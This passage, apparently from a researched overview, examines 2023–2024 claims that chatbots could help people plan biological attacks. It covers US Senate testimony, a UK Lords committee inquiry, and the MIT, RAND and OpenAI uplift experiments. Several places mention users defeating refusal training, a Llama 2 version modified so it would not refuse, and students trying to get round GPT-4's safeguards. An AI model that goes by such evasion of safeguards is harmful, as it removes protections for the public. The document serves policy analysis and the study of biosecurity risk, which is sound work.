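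His spoken answer on the size of the risk was more careful. He said RAND was still working it out and had not finished its trial of teams with and without AI.

The written claim and the spoken admission are compatible only because "assist" is a weak word, which would also describe the help an attacker gets from a library. RAND was trying to find out whether AI models gave more help than existing sources. The finished study, published in January 2024, found no statistically significant difference between the plans of the two groups. Even a large difference would have supported only part of what Alstott wrote, because the teams drew up plans but did not implement them.

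He made six recommendations, and two of them would be useful whether or not he was right about chatbots.

| Recommendation | Details | Value against biological attacks if chatbots add little |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large computing clusters | For example, those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips; operators would also need cybersecurity and checks on who runs very large computations | Little |
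| Protection of powerful models against theft and leaks | Possible threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations in training | Little |
| Independent assessment of the same models | Before training, at intervals during it and before release, with unsafe models held back | Would help to show that the danger was small |
| A safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Open to companies and government | Little |
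| Identity checks on customers of gene synthesis | Would include remote-controlled laboratories and makers of desktop synthesis machines | Unaffected |
| Mandatory gene synthesis screening | Above a threshold length, with a shared and regularly updated screening system | Unaffected |

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which President Biden's executive order on AI also used the following month, was several times more computing than any developer had yet put into a model. Alstott's rules on theft and independent assessment would therefore have exempted every existing model, including Llama 2 and whichever ones he believed could already assist an attacker. His most direct remedies for misuse of those models were the two measures on gene synthesis.

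### Murdick's objection

Murdick spoke immediately after Alstott. He called the concern "very well laid out" but disagreed, saying the information barrier was already extremely low and other interventions probably deserved higher priority.

Murdick gave his reasons more fully in *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023), where he argued that recent coverage of chatbots helping non-experts towards a pandemic might exaggerate the threat. The coverage followed a paper on the MIT classroom exercise that Bengio had cited in July. Murdick wrote that a motivated person could already find plenty of scientific information and protocols online, learn basic laboratory techniques from YouTube, and order kits designed to teach school students how to engineer bacteria. He regarded chatbots "at this stage" as a convenient tool for bringing information together in context, and did not think they made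 a major difference.

The public can check Murdick's examples, unlike Harris's output or Anthropic's study. But the examples are of elementary knowledge, and Amodei had been worried about specialised steps that textbooks leave out. A school kit is poor evidence that those steps are easy to learn. Murdick also did not cite any test of how far people get with online sources alone, so his low estimate of the information barrier was no better measured than Alstott's high one.

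His objection applied only to the chatbots of September 2023, so it did not rule out Amodei's forecast. He advised Congress to keep monitoring the threats it did not prioritise, since a low priority could move to the top of the list "next month or in two years".

In the meantime, Murdick wanted regulators to focus on physical experiments and materials. Companies that make custom DNA had no legal duty to screen their orders, because the 2010 federal guidance was voluntary. He proposed requiring all of them to screen.

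### Allen's history of falling costs

Allen argued from the history of technology. In his written statement, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, he described a trend in which activities once reserved for governments come within reach of companies, small groups and even individuals. New space rockets used to cost billions of dollars and require thousands of workers, but SpaceX developed its Falcon 1 for $90 million with a staff of around 500. In the fighting for Mosul in 2016, Islamic State drones, which typically cost $650 each, flew over 300 missions within a month, about 100 of which delivered explosives.

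For biology, Allen compared Aum Shinrikyo with the American wartime programme, which had some 4,000 people and a budget of roughly $40 million over several years ($690 million in 2023 dollars). Aum Shinrikyo had much less money than any state, but some of its members had studied at or had ties to legitimate research institutions in biology and medicine. Allen added that genetic engineering had since become far cheaper and simpler, so a later group like Aum Shinrikyo might be able to create a highly contagious and highly lethal pathogen.

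This comparison is weaker than the other two. Falcon 1 reached orbit and the drones delivered their explosives, so in both cases the lower figure is the cost of something that worked. Aum Shinrikyo failed, so its spending doesn't show how much success would have cost. The wartime programme may also have been larger than a terrorist group would need, since it was meant to supply an army.

What Aum Shinrikyo's failure implies about AI depends on why the group failed. If its members lacked necessary knowledge, a chatbot that supplied it would have made them much more dangerous, which was Alstott's fear. If they had the knowledge but failed at the practical work, a better source of information would have changed little, and Murdick was right to put physical controls first. An attacker who completes many of the steps, as Aum Shinrikyo did, may still not have a working weapon. The attempts also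 date from the 1990s, when far less scientific material was online, so they are poor evidence of how hard it was to get the necessary information in 2023.

The biological part of Allen's prepared argument was about genetic engineering and did not mention AI. He brought up AI when answering Romney, explaining that American biosecurity rules mostly apply to lists of known agents, whereas AI could help someone develop a new one that is on no list. That danger has more to do with biological design tools and trained users than with a novice using a chatbot, so it neither supports nor weakens Harris's story.

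### Where Alstott and Murdick differed

The two men disagreed about fewer things than their conclusions suggest.

| Premise | Alstott | Murdick |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers are short of information | Yes; information has been the last barrier | Largely no; that barrier is already extremely low |
| The AI of 2023 reduces the shortage | Yes, from conception to implementation | Only by making information more convenient to gather |
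| The physical barriers are low | Yes, for an agent that can cause a pandemic | Controls on materials are too weak, since nobody has to screen DNA orders |
| Better AI will make attacks easier | Yes, until one person could cause a pandemic | No forecast; monitor it |
| AI models need new controls because of biology | Yes, together with controls on gene synthesis | Controls on materials should come first |

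On the first premise, Alstott and Murdick may have been talking about different information. Alstott wanted to protect "exquisite technical information", while Murdick's examples were tutorials and school kits. They could both be right if the basics are freely available but the last specialised details are scarce. In that case, those details determine how many people can attack, and the availability of the rest is little reassurance.

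Alstott also treated information and expertise as one barrier when he told Hassan what had stopped non-state actors in the past. The distinction matters for AI because a chatbot can pass on written information, but expertise includes tacit knowledge. Neither witness offered evidence on whether a chatbot could make up for a lack of tacit knowledge.

Alstott based his view of the physical barriers on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to obtain fissile material, whereas a contagious disease multiplies in the people it infects. This is a good reason to think that a pandemic needs less production than other weapons, but it does not explain how an attacker would obtain a working agent or the skill to handle it. He excluded anthrax, the weapon in Harris's story, from this argument.

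If Murdick was right about information and Alstott was right about the physical barriers, almost nothing except a lack of intent prevents a catastrophe. But Alstott also said that groups with the intent had tried and that none had succeeded. Either one of the barriers was higher than one of the men believed, or there had been too few attempts to tell. Allen's statement suggests another possibility, although he was discussing drones. He noted that ransomware was technically feasible long before criminals used it widely, so a period without attacks does not prove that a method is infeasible.

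No senator asked either man to answer the other. At the end, Hassan invited the witnesses to comment on anything their colleagues had said. Murdick talked about software liability, the need for AI skills, and starting with simple institutions. Alstott called for a part of government with a clear mission to deal with threats from broadly capable AI.

### Agreement on DNA and the senators' reactions

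All three witnesses wanted better control of custom DNA. Alstott and Murdick both favoured compulsory screening. Allen wanted the government to fund research that would help suppliers recognise a dangerous sequence even if nobody had made it before. A check against known agents would catch a buyer who had learned from a chatbot what to order, but it might miss a new design, which limits what the other two proposals could achieve. Even so, a senator could have supported screening without deciding who was right about chatbots. Neither Hassan nor Romney asked a follow-up question about screening.

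Hassan was more interested in the AI itself. She wanted research into systems that criminals could not easily abuse, and hoped that hardware could eventually be restricted to running only those systems. Murdick supported the research but told her he knew of no clear direction for how such a hardware control could work. Hassan agreed with Romney that the downsides deserved more attention than the benefits, and closed by saying the witnesses had given the senators "some new problems to try to solve".

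Romney said at the outset that he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it. After the opening statements, which included Murdick's objection, he said the hearing had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". He estimated that he understood about half of the recommendations, perhaps less, and thought it unrealistic to expect senators to draft a detailed bill. He asked who should be in charge and how much time there was. Alstott replied that no part of government had clear authority over an AI system that would predictably get millions of people killed, and named several departments that could take responsibility. Only Murdick responded directly on timing, and nobody gave a date for biological weapons. Murdick said there was no time to lose in collecting information on harms that were already happening, and that the superintelligent machines of science fiction were further off.

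In his opening remarks, Romney had mentioned a study that compared consultants who used AI with consultants who did not. The AI group did better work in most cases. RAND was using the same basic design to study biological weapons. When Alstott said that the experiment was unfinished, neither Romney nor Hassan asked when the results would be ready.

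## Evidence to UK parliamentary committees, 2023–2024

On 19 September 2023, the day Alstott and Murdick disagreed at a Senate hearing, Stuart Russell told a House of Lords committee that some American national security specialists were worried that AI could help terrorists develop biological weapons. In its February 2024 report, the committee concluded that AI was not likely to cause a catastrophe in the UK within three years, by biological or other means, although the committee could not rule one out.

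### Matt Clifford's two-year warning

In early June 2023, about seven weeks before Amodei testified, Matt Clifford gave a two-year timeframe for dangerous AI threats, but he did so in a TalkTV interview and not in evidence to Parliament. He was advising the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on a new government taskforce for AI models and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). Verdict quoted him as saying that with bioweapons or cyber attacks, there could be "really very dangerous threats to humans that could kill many humans – not all humans". He expected this "simply from where we would expect models to be in two years’ time".

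IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns* also quotes Clifford as saying that people could already use AI "to create new recipes for bio weapons". This was a stronger claim about existing systems than any Amodei made to the Senate in July. Clifford later said that headlines about AI killing many humans within two years did not reflect his views.

His complaint is partly justified. In the quoted sentence, the two years refer to how good the models would be, so he was forecasting that AI could pose such a threat by June 2025. Readers of the headlines could easily have thought he was forecasting deaths by then. No MP or peer was there to ask him what he based the forecast on.

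### Two inquiries and a three-year horizon

Two parliamentary committees were working on AI in the summer of 2023. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was examining how to govern AI as a whole, and published an interim report in August 2023 and a final one in May 2024. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee focused on large language models. It listed the Commons interim report among the literature it wanted to build on rather than repeat, but relied on other sources when it wrote about biological weapons.

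The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) describes an inquiry that opened on 7 July 2023. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses over the autumn and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, with Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as its specialist adviser.

Baroness Stowell, the Conservative peer who chaired the committee, announced at the first hearing that it would concentrate on the next three years and what the UK had to do to be ready in time. Like Amodei's two to three years, this period was a planning horizon not derived from evidence about biology. But the committee chose it before hearing any witnesses and included it in its questions, so peers could compare the answers, whereas the senators in July had to use whatever dates their witnesses offered.

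### Hogarth and Brooks on 12 September 2023

At that first hearing, on 12 September 2023, Ian Hogarth made the government's case for worrying about biology. Hogarth, a technology investor, had been chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Clifford had helped to plan, for eleven weeks. He said that an AI very capable of manipulating biology could be used to "lower the barriers to entry" for a biological attack (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He did not claim that any existing model could do this, and he gave no date.

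Hogarth was more definite about the urgency. He said people inside the leading AI companies and laboratories had begun to point to dangers in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and there had been briefings on "potentially quite consequential increases in risks". His taskforce therefore started with national security. He also insisted that companies should not be "marking their own homework" on safety. By his own account, however, the warnings came at least partly from the industry he had been appointed to check, and his team was too new to have checked much. The department had one researcher with a machine learning background when he arrived, and he now had ten specialists.

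Hogarth shared Amodei's view that computing power drives progress. He said the computing power used for a given model had grown by a factor of 100 million in the past decade and might grow by up to another factor of a million in the next. That upper figure implies growth of about four times a year, or roughly 60 times over the committee's three years. This is near the low end of Amodei's range, since his rates for the number and speed of chips, excluding better algorithms, give growth of between 22 and 1,000 times over the same period. Hogarth expected "some pretty breathtaking capabilities" to follow but, like Amodei, offered no measurement that connected computing power to success at biological tasks.

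Baroness Harding, a Conservative member, thought the taskforce was too narrow. She noted that its advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and doubted that AI researchers alone could design good safeguards. Hogarth answered that he was bringing in the state's existing experts on cyber and biological attacks. He said the taskforce was starting with those dangers because neglecting them could do very great harm. Harding did not ask what the briefings had said about biology.

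Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that publishes open models, wanted the government to focus more on small and open models and less on the few largest ones. But he accepted that biology was a special case. He distinguished between the use of a model in an unsuitable setting, deliberate misuse, and new abilities that emerge in larger models, giving the synthesis of a dangerous biological molecule as an example of such an ability. He expected that developers of such models would in future have to pass a government evaluation, perhaps before release. This was a notable concession because Stability AI depended on open release, although a rule confined to the largest models would have applied mainly to its competitors.

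Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, told the peers that her background was in bioscience. She named disinformation, disruption to jobs and cyber attacks as the short-term risks that concerned her most. She was giving a quick overview, so her omission of biological weapons is only weak evidence that she thought them less pressing.

### Russell's report from the United States

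A week later, Harding asked a panel about dangers that already existed or could emerge within one to three years. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 19 September records that Russell, a computer scientist, put disinformation first and then mentioned biological weapons, attributing the concern to "some of the national security people in the US". He did not say who they were, what they had seen or whether he agreed with them. The peers therefore heard the concern second-hand, on the same day that American senators could question Alstott directly.

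Russell said that developers trained their models to refuse requests for help with such weapons, but that several research groups, including his own, had shown that users could defeat this training. Like Harris's account of Llama 2, this is evidence about safeguards rather than uplift.

He proposed a set of "red lines". If testing showed that a system would advise terrorists on building biological weapons, the developer could not release it. If the system gave such advice after release, the authorities would recall it at once. Russell had suggested much the same to the Senate in July. An advantage of this rule is that a regulator would not need to estimate uplift before acting. But it would still have to decide what counts as advice, since a strict reading could cover a passage from a textbook.

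Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the LLM developer Cohere, disagreed with Russell about the risk of human extinction. He saw no strong risk of it from LLMs, and certainly none that called for a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change. He classed the technology as a "limited" risk, but he defined that category as everything short of extinction, including threats to national security. An attack that killed thousands of people would therefore still count as limited. Nobody asked him about biological weapons, and we can infer little about his view of them from his scepticism about extinction.

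The most concrete evidence that afternoon was about computer crime. Chris Anley of NCC Group, which responds to cyber attacks on its clients, reported "little to no direct evidence" that AI had played a part in those attacks. His researchers found that LLMs made attackers slightly more efficient and slightly more capable. Anley had this evidence because cyber attacks, unlike biological ones, happen often enough for a company to study.

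### McLean on the missing evidence

On 28 November, Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, gave the most useful testimony on how to judge the claim. Baroness Fraser, another Conservative member, asked whether the UK had warning indicators for catastrophic AI risks like those for pandemics. McLean said it could not have them yet, because nobody had "an engineer’s description between here and the catastrophic risk". Her answer is in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day's first session.

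She chose pandemics as her contrast because she knew the subject. She said she could explain in detail what would have to happen for a case of swine flu reported the day before to become a pandemic. In a biological attack, scientists understand how a contagious disease would spread once people were infected, but nobody had written down, in a form that others could test, the stages between a chatbot's answer and a working weapon, or said which measurements would show that AI was making each stage easier.

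McLean also said that the experts disagreed so widely partly because "there is not that much evidence", and she expected the next generation of models to provide some. She warned the committee not to assume that companies were on one side and academics on the other. She agreed with Lord Lipsey, a Labour peer, that the disparity of opinion made policy harder.

Her standard for better evidence was reproducibility, which she said was not yet a tradition in this part of science. Asked about regulating LLMs like medicines, she compared AI testing with drug development, in which researchers first try a drug in a test tube, then usually in animals, then in very small numbers of people. The new AI Safety Institute, which had grown out of Hogarth's taskforce, still had to devise the equivalent of each stage. By her standard, the private study behind Amodei's forecast was not yet evidence that others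 could use, because no outsider could repeat it.

The developers and officials did not claim to have better measurements. OpenAI wrote to the committee that scientific measurement of the risks from the most advanced systems was "still nascent". In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 8 November, John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, said he did not believe that engineers could yet analyse an LLM as they analyse aircraft software. An hour after McLean gave evidence, Sam Cannicott, an official appearing with the AI minister Viscount Camrose, said that evaluating the abilities of leading models "really only sits in the hands of industry". He told the peers, in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for the second session, that the government was building its own capacity to do this.

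### How the committee graded catastrophe

In its report, published on 2 February 2024, the committee rated the dangers of LLMs on a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies the UK might face. The scale runs from "minor", with one to eight deaths, to "catastrophic", with more than 1,000. The committee also judged how soon each kind of danger might occur.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Size | Judgement on timing |
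|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term security risks | Cyber attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images, disinformation | Minor to moderate, so at most 200 deaths | The most immediate over the next three years |
| Catastrophic risks | Biological or chemical release, destructive cyber tools, failure of critical infrastructure | More than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in damage | Not likely within three years, but possible |
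| Existential risks | Loss of human control over highly intelligent systems | A global threat to human life | Almost certainly not within three years, and highly likely not within ten |

The committee devoted one paragraph to biological and chemical weapons. It wrote that a model might lower the barriers to creating and releasing an agent, and that there was evidence that LLMs could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic and give advice on making and obtaining them. It cited the paper on the MIT classroom exercise that Bengio had used in July. It added that an attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities. For this it cited a paper on ChemCrow (an LLM connected to chemistry software) and a report on AI and the life sciences by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security.

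The paragraph is more careful than most of what senators heard, because the committee separates information from the other barriers. But the classroom exercise was about people without scientific training, whereas the committee expected the technology to appeal to sophisticated terrorist groups, armed groups and hostile states. Evidence that a chatbot can inform a novice is weak support for a claim about people who may already have the knowledge. The committee also did not say whether the same advice was available without an LLM. RAND published its comparison of teams with and without AI in the month when the peers were completing their report, and they did not cite it in this paragraph.

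The evidence for the committee's estimate of likelihood is weaker than the firm wording suggests. In the body of the chapter, the committee wrote that most of its evidence suggested catastrophes were "less likely" within three years, but its formal conclusion called them "not likely". That is a standalone judgement, whereas "less likely" can mean only less likely than the everyday crimes discussed a few pages earlier.

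The oral evidence cited for this judgement is Stowell's exchange with Blunsom and Russell about existential risk. They discussed superintelligence and whether machines could make long-term plans, but neither estimated the chance of a biological attack. The committee also cited five written submissions, from the Royal Academy of Engineering, the government's science department, and three companies that develop LLMs (Microsoft, OpenAI, and Google with its subsidiary Google DeepMind). Elsewhere in the chapter, the peers warned that some organisations might have an interest in emphasising or downplaying risk. A company that sells LLMs has a reason to call a disaster unlikely, although Amodei's testimony shows that not all developers do so.

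A figure that the committee used for another purpose supports the estimate better. Terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021. A single event that passed the catastrophic threshold would kill more than ten times as many people as terrorists did in those eighteen years. Such an event is therefore improbable in any given three years unless something has changed a great deal. The figure is not evidence of whether AI was that change, which was the point in dispute.

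The committee also limited its conclusion to events causing more than 1,000 deaths in the UK, which it judged unlikely. On its scale, a biological attack that killed 50 people would be "moderate", and one that killed 500 would be "significant". The committee discussed terrorists using LLMs for instructions on building weapons as a near-term danger, but did not specify biological weapons. Its conclusion therefore does not amount to a finding that AI-assisted bioterrorism was unlikely.

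McLean's evidence visibly influenced what the committee said next. After saying that a catastrophe was not likely, the committee acknowledged that there were no indicators to warn of a sudden escalation in AI abilities, and called this an "intelligence blind spot". The two statements are compatible, because one can think an event improbable and still have little confidence in the estimate. The peers asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the "engineering pathways" to catastrophe and the warning signs along them, which was almost exactly the description McLean had said was missing.

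### Why the committee asked for a change of emphasis

The same report criticised the government for having "recently pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". Stowell had put this criticism to Camrose in November. He thought it was a false choice, because people would adopt AI only if it was safe, but he acknowledged that the emphasis had moved towards safety since the government published its plans for AI regulation in March 2023.

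The committee objected partly on economic grounds. It feared that Britain would fall behind its competitors and depend on foreign companies for an essential technology, and it thought that a country without a strong AI industry would have little influence over international rules. Its other concern was which harms deserved attention first. The peers had found that LLMs mainly made existing crimes cheaper and easier. Criminals were already using AI to produce child sexual abuse images, for instance, and a general election was due within a year.

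The government's spending gave some grounds for concern. Camrose told Harding that the AI Safety Institute would receive about £400 million over the rest of the decade. Harding also asked for the budget of the central risk function, the team in Camrose's department that monitored every kind of AI risk and advised regulators. His official Lizzie Greenhalgh did not know the figure and offered to provide it in writing.

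Several sceptical submissions supported the change. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would gain from lighter rules, was among those suggesting that talk of existential risk distracted from smaller and more immediate dangers. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who did not obviously share that interest, wrote that current systems' capabilities were "meaningfully different" from what an existential threat would require. But in the passages the committee used, both disputed the risk of extinction. The committee cited neither against the claim about biological weapons, so their scepticism should not count as dissent on that point.

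The committee adopted their view of existential risk, calling wider concerns about it "exaggerated", and treated catastrophic risk separately. It asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models and thought it would be naive to depend on voluntary promises from a few firms. It rejected a ban on open models as disproportionate and probably ineffective, even though Google DeepMind had told it that users could get round any safeguards once a model was openly available. The peers wanted the AI Safety Institute to find ways to track such models instead, and to review when it was safe to publish one in full. They asked ministers to talk less about biological and other catastrophes but wanted more public work on them, most of which they left to the institute.

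### The government's reply and the Lords debate

Before the report appeared, the committee wrote to ministers to ask what they were doing about the near-term threats, and Camrose replied on 16 January 2024. On terrorism, he mentioned the existing counter-terrorism strategy and the monitoring of terrorists' early experiments with generative AI. According to the committee, the government declined to say whether it was expanding any of these measures.

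The formal response to the report came on 2 May 2024, three months after publication, according to the inquiry's record on the UK Parliament website. That same day, Stowell wrote to the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, who replied two weeks later. Labour replaced the Conservatives in government after the July general election, before the Lords had debated the report.

Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that debate, which took place on 21 November 2024. Stowell was pleased that the government had taken up some of the committee's suggestions for a register of AI risks. She still wanted better early warning of "more catastrophic risks such as biological attacks", nine months after the committee had called this an immediate priority. She thought early warning had become more important because AI systems were increasingly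 able to act on their own. But she then told the House that it could not let fear dominate and that the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities.

Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that an AI catastrophe was not imminent but thought the risk needed a regulatory response. He compared this with medicine and defence, where governments limit development to protect people. His example of the danger was superintelligent AI, and he mentioned biotechnology only as a field that would become more disruptive when combined with generative AI.

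Lord Vallance, a science minister and McLean's predecessor as chief scientific adviser, replied for the government, according to Hansard. He was unusually well placed to understand her complaint that nobody had described the path to catastrophe, because his former post involved advising ministers on such questions.

### Likelihood, dissent and dates in the two legislatures

The Lords committee handled likelihood better than the Senate committees did, mainly because it had to put its assessment in writing. Senators never asked Amodei to reconcile "substantial risk" with "likely". The peers specified the number of deaths, the place and the period, so a reader can tell what would count as the event, but they gave no probability. Schumer's eighth forum asked participants for probabilities, but only of doom in general. Neither legislature asked an expert for the probability of a defined biological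 event and the reasons for it.

The Senate did better at hearing dissent, at least on one afternoon, when Murdick contradicted Alstott. The Lords committee held thirteen evidence sessions between September and November 2023, yet neither panel that mentioned biological weapons included a biosecurity specialist, and no other witness on those panels challenged what Hogarth or Russell said about them. The peers did seek disagreement, but on extinction, open models and copyright. Their slower procedure would have let them send Hogarth's claim to a biologist and publish the answer. Instead, in their paragraph on biology, they set one group of published sources against another, which added some balance but gave them no chance to question anyone.

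The timeframes differ partly because different people chose them. Amodei chose his own, and senators repeated or shortened it. The Lords committee set a three-year period for everyone who gave evidence and used the same period for its own conclusion. That period ends in February 2027 if counted from the report's publication, later than Clifford's two years, which ended in June 2025, and Amodei's timeframe, which ended in July 2026.

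Amodei forecast what AI could do without safeguards, while the peers judged whether a disaster would actually happen in the UK with whatever safeguards companies and governments had in place. The committee's conclusion is therefore not a rejection of his forecast. If there is no catastrophic attack by February 2027, the committee's estimate will look reasonable, but that alone will not show whether Amodei was right about the models.

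## Experiments that tested the claim, 2023–2024

Between June 2023 and January 2024, researchers published four experiments on whether chatbots could help people plan a biological attack. Two came from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their collaborators, one from RAND and one from OpenAI. Only RAND and OpenAI compared people who had a chatbot with people who had the internet alone. Neither reported a statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. All four experiments tested 2023 models, which newer models have since surpassed. The results therefore show how strong the evidence was when the witnesses testified, but not what AI can do now.

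### Two MIT experiments without a control group

Bengio and the Lords committee both relied on a classroom exercise that Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Students with no scientific training asked several chatbots, including GPT-4, how to cause a pandemic. They worked in three groups of three or four, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a research review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024). Within an hour the chatbots had named four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and offered advice on obtaining them. Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make such agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. However, no group tried the same task with a search engine, so the exercise could not measure uplift. It also did not test whether the students could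 have carried out the advice.

In the second MIT experiment, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues gave participants two versions of the open-weight model Llama 2, the standard one and one modified so that it would not refuse. The participants openly pretended to be planning an attack with a virus from a past pandemic. Their knowledge of biology ranged from college to graduate level, and they found several of the necessary steps but not all, as the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn reported in *Propaganda or Science* (2023). The study documented what Harris had told senators in private a month earlier, that people who can modify an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. It could not measure uplift, because once again nobody attempted the task with the internet alone. The researchers had compiled their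 checklist of steps from public sources, so an expert evidently did not need Llama 2, but how far the participants would have got without it is unknown. Gopal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that future models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, although an experiment on one generation of model cannot show a trend.

### RAND's teams of pretend attackers

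RAND published a preliminary report on its own experiment in October 2023. RAND reported that the LLMs had not produced explicit instructions for making a biological weapon but had offered guidance that could help someone plan an attack. The report did not establish whether this guidance went beyond what was already online. In January, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) published the results of that comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*.

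RAND formed twelve teams of three researchers, who played attackers in four scenarios. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a foreign terrorist faction and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. RAND used these labels instead of naming the models, and assigned the teams at random. It suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of LLMs. Team members had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours each, to write a plan.

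Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, judged the plans on a scale from 1 to 9. They first scored alone, then met for two days to hear the reasons behind the highest and lowest scores, and then scored again. RAND combined a plan's biological feasibility *B* and its operational feasibility *O* into one viability score,

*V* = √(*B* × *O*).

A plan that scored 4 for biology and 9 for operations would get 6, rather than the ordinary average of 6.5. The formula penalises a plan that is strong in one and weak in the other, which is sensible because an attack needs both.

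| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Plans from the eight teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower on average than those from the four teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. Neither LLM showed a significant effect on its own. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that the judges called satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the LLMs of summer 2023.

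The chat records show that LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought it might even have slowed them down. The low scores for the LLM teams may therefore partly reflect safeguards, at least with LLM A. Amodei's forecast was about AI without appropriate safeguards, but RAND did not test any model that lacked safeguards.

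Three more teams, all with an LLM, worked on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, and their plans came last and third from last of the fifteen. The other team was highly skilled with LLMs and scored 5.24, the highest score in the study. However, only four judges scored that plan, and it did not go through the group discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The team's success also had little to do with its LLM. Mouton and colleagues attributed the biological part to diligent reading of academic papers, which they considered perhaps a more worrying source than the chatbots.

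RAND came closest to testing novices with the two weakest of these teams. Their poor scores show that an LLM did not turn them into competent planners. But RAND had no similar team that used only the internet, so nobody can say whether, or how much, the LLM helped them.

### How much RAND's result rules out

With twelve teams, one team's skill could noticeably shift an average. The four teams without an LLM scored between 2.99 and 4.32, and one of them spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario.

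The published figures indicate how much uncertainty this creates. RAND reported a t-value of −0.49, which is the difference divided by its standard error. The standard error is how much the difference would typically vary if RAND repeated the study with new teams. Dividing the 0.22-point difference by 0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a conventional 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. RAND's data are hard to reconcile with LLMs improving plans by more than a point, but they are consistent with a gain of half a point.

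Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point but would have needed ten times as many teams to detect one of 0.22. The tenfold figure seems optimistic, because that many teams would multiply the t-value by √10, to about 1.5, which is still below the usual threshold for statistical significance of about 2.

The report stated that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND was less careful when it announced them, declaring that "large language models do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". Walsh (2024), who noted the declaration in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought it might overstate the results because the teams had only written plans. The announcement dropped the conditions on the finding, just as newspapers had dropped those on Amodei's forecast the previous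 summer.

The finding counts against part of Alstott's claim to the Senate that existing models could already assist attackers from conception to execution. His RAND colleagues tested LLMs from summer 2023 on the planning part of that claim and found no measurable advantage. He could not have known the outcome, because dated extracts from the chats show that RAND's teams were still using the LLMs on 22 September 2023, three days after his testimony. The study does not address Matheny's warning of March 2023, because he was mainly worried about governments using biological design tools, and RAND tested neither.

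### OpenAI's study of experts and students

OpenAI published a larger experiment, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, on 31 January 2024. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half the internet alone. Casagrande, who had told one of Schumer's forums about his consultancy's controlled experiments, co-wrote the paper, and his company Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks.

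Each participant worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of an attack from the first idea to release. The tasks covered different agents so that nobody would learn how to make any one weapon. Specialists who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10 for accuracy (whether they included the key steps) and completeness (whether they gave the details needed to carry out those steps). OpenAI also measured how original the answers were, how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

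| Group | Version of GPT-4 | Average gain in accuracy | Average gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research version that did not refuse | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | Standard version with safeguards | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Neither group worked faster with GPT-4, and their answers were unoriginal with or without it. On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 raised the students' accuracy to the level of experts who had only the internet. OpenAI called the overall effect "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

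The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, and some of the students spent a good deal of time trying to get round the standard version's safeguards, so the table is not good evidence that GPT-4 helped experts more than beginners. The students were also not really beginners. Their median age was 25, and OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than it had expected. Neither RAND nor OpenAI therefore ran a controlled test on people with no training in biology, the group Amodei feared AI would enable to build a weapon.

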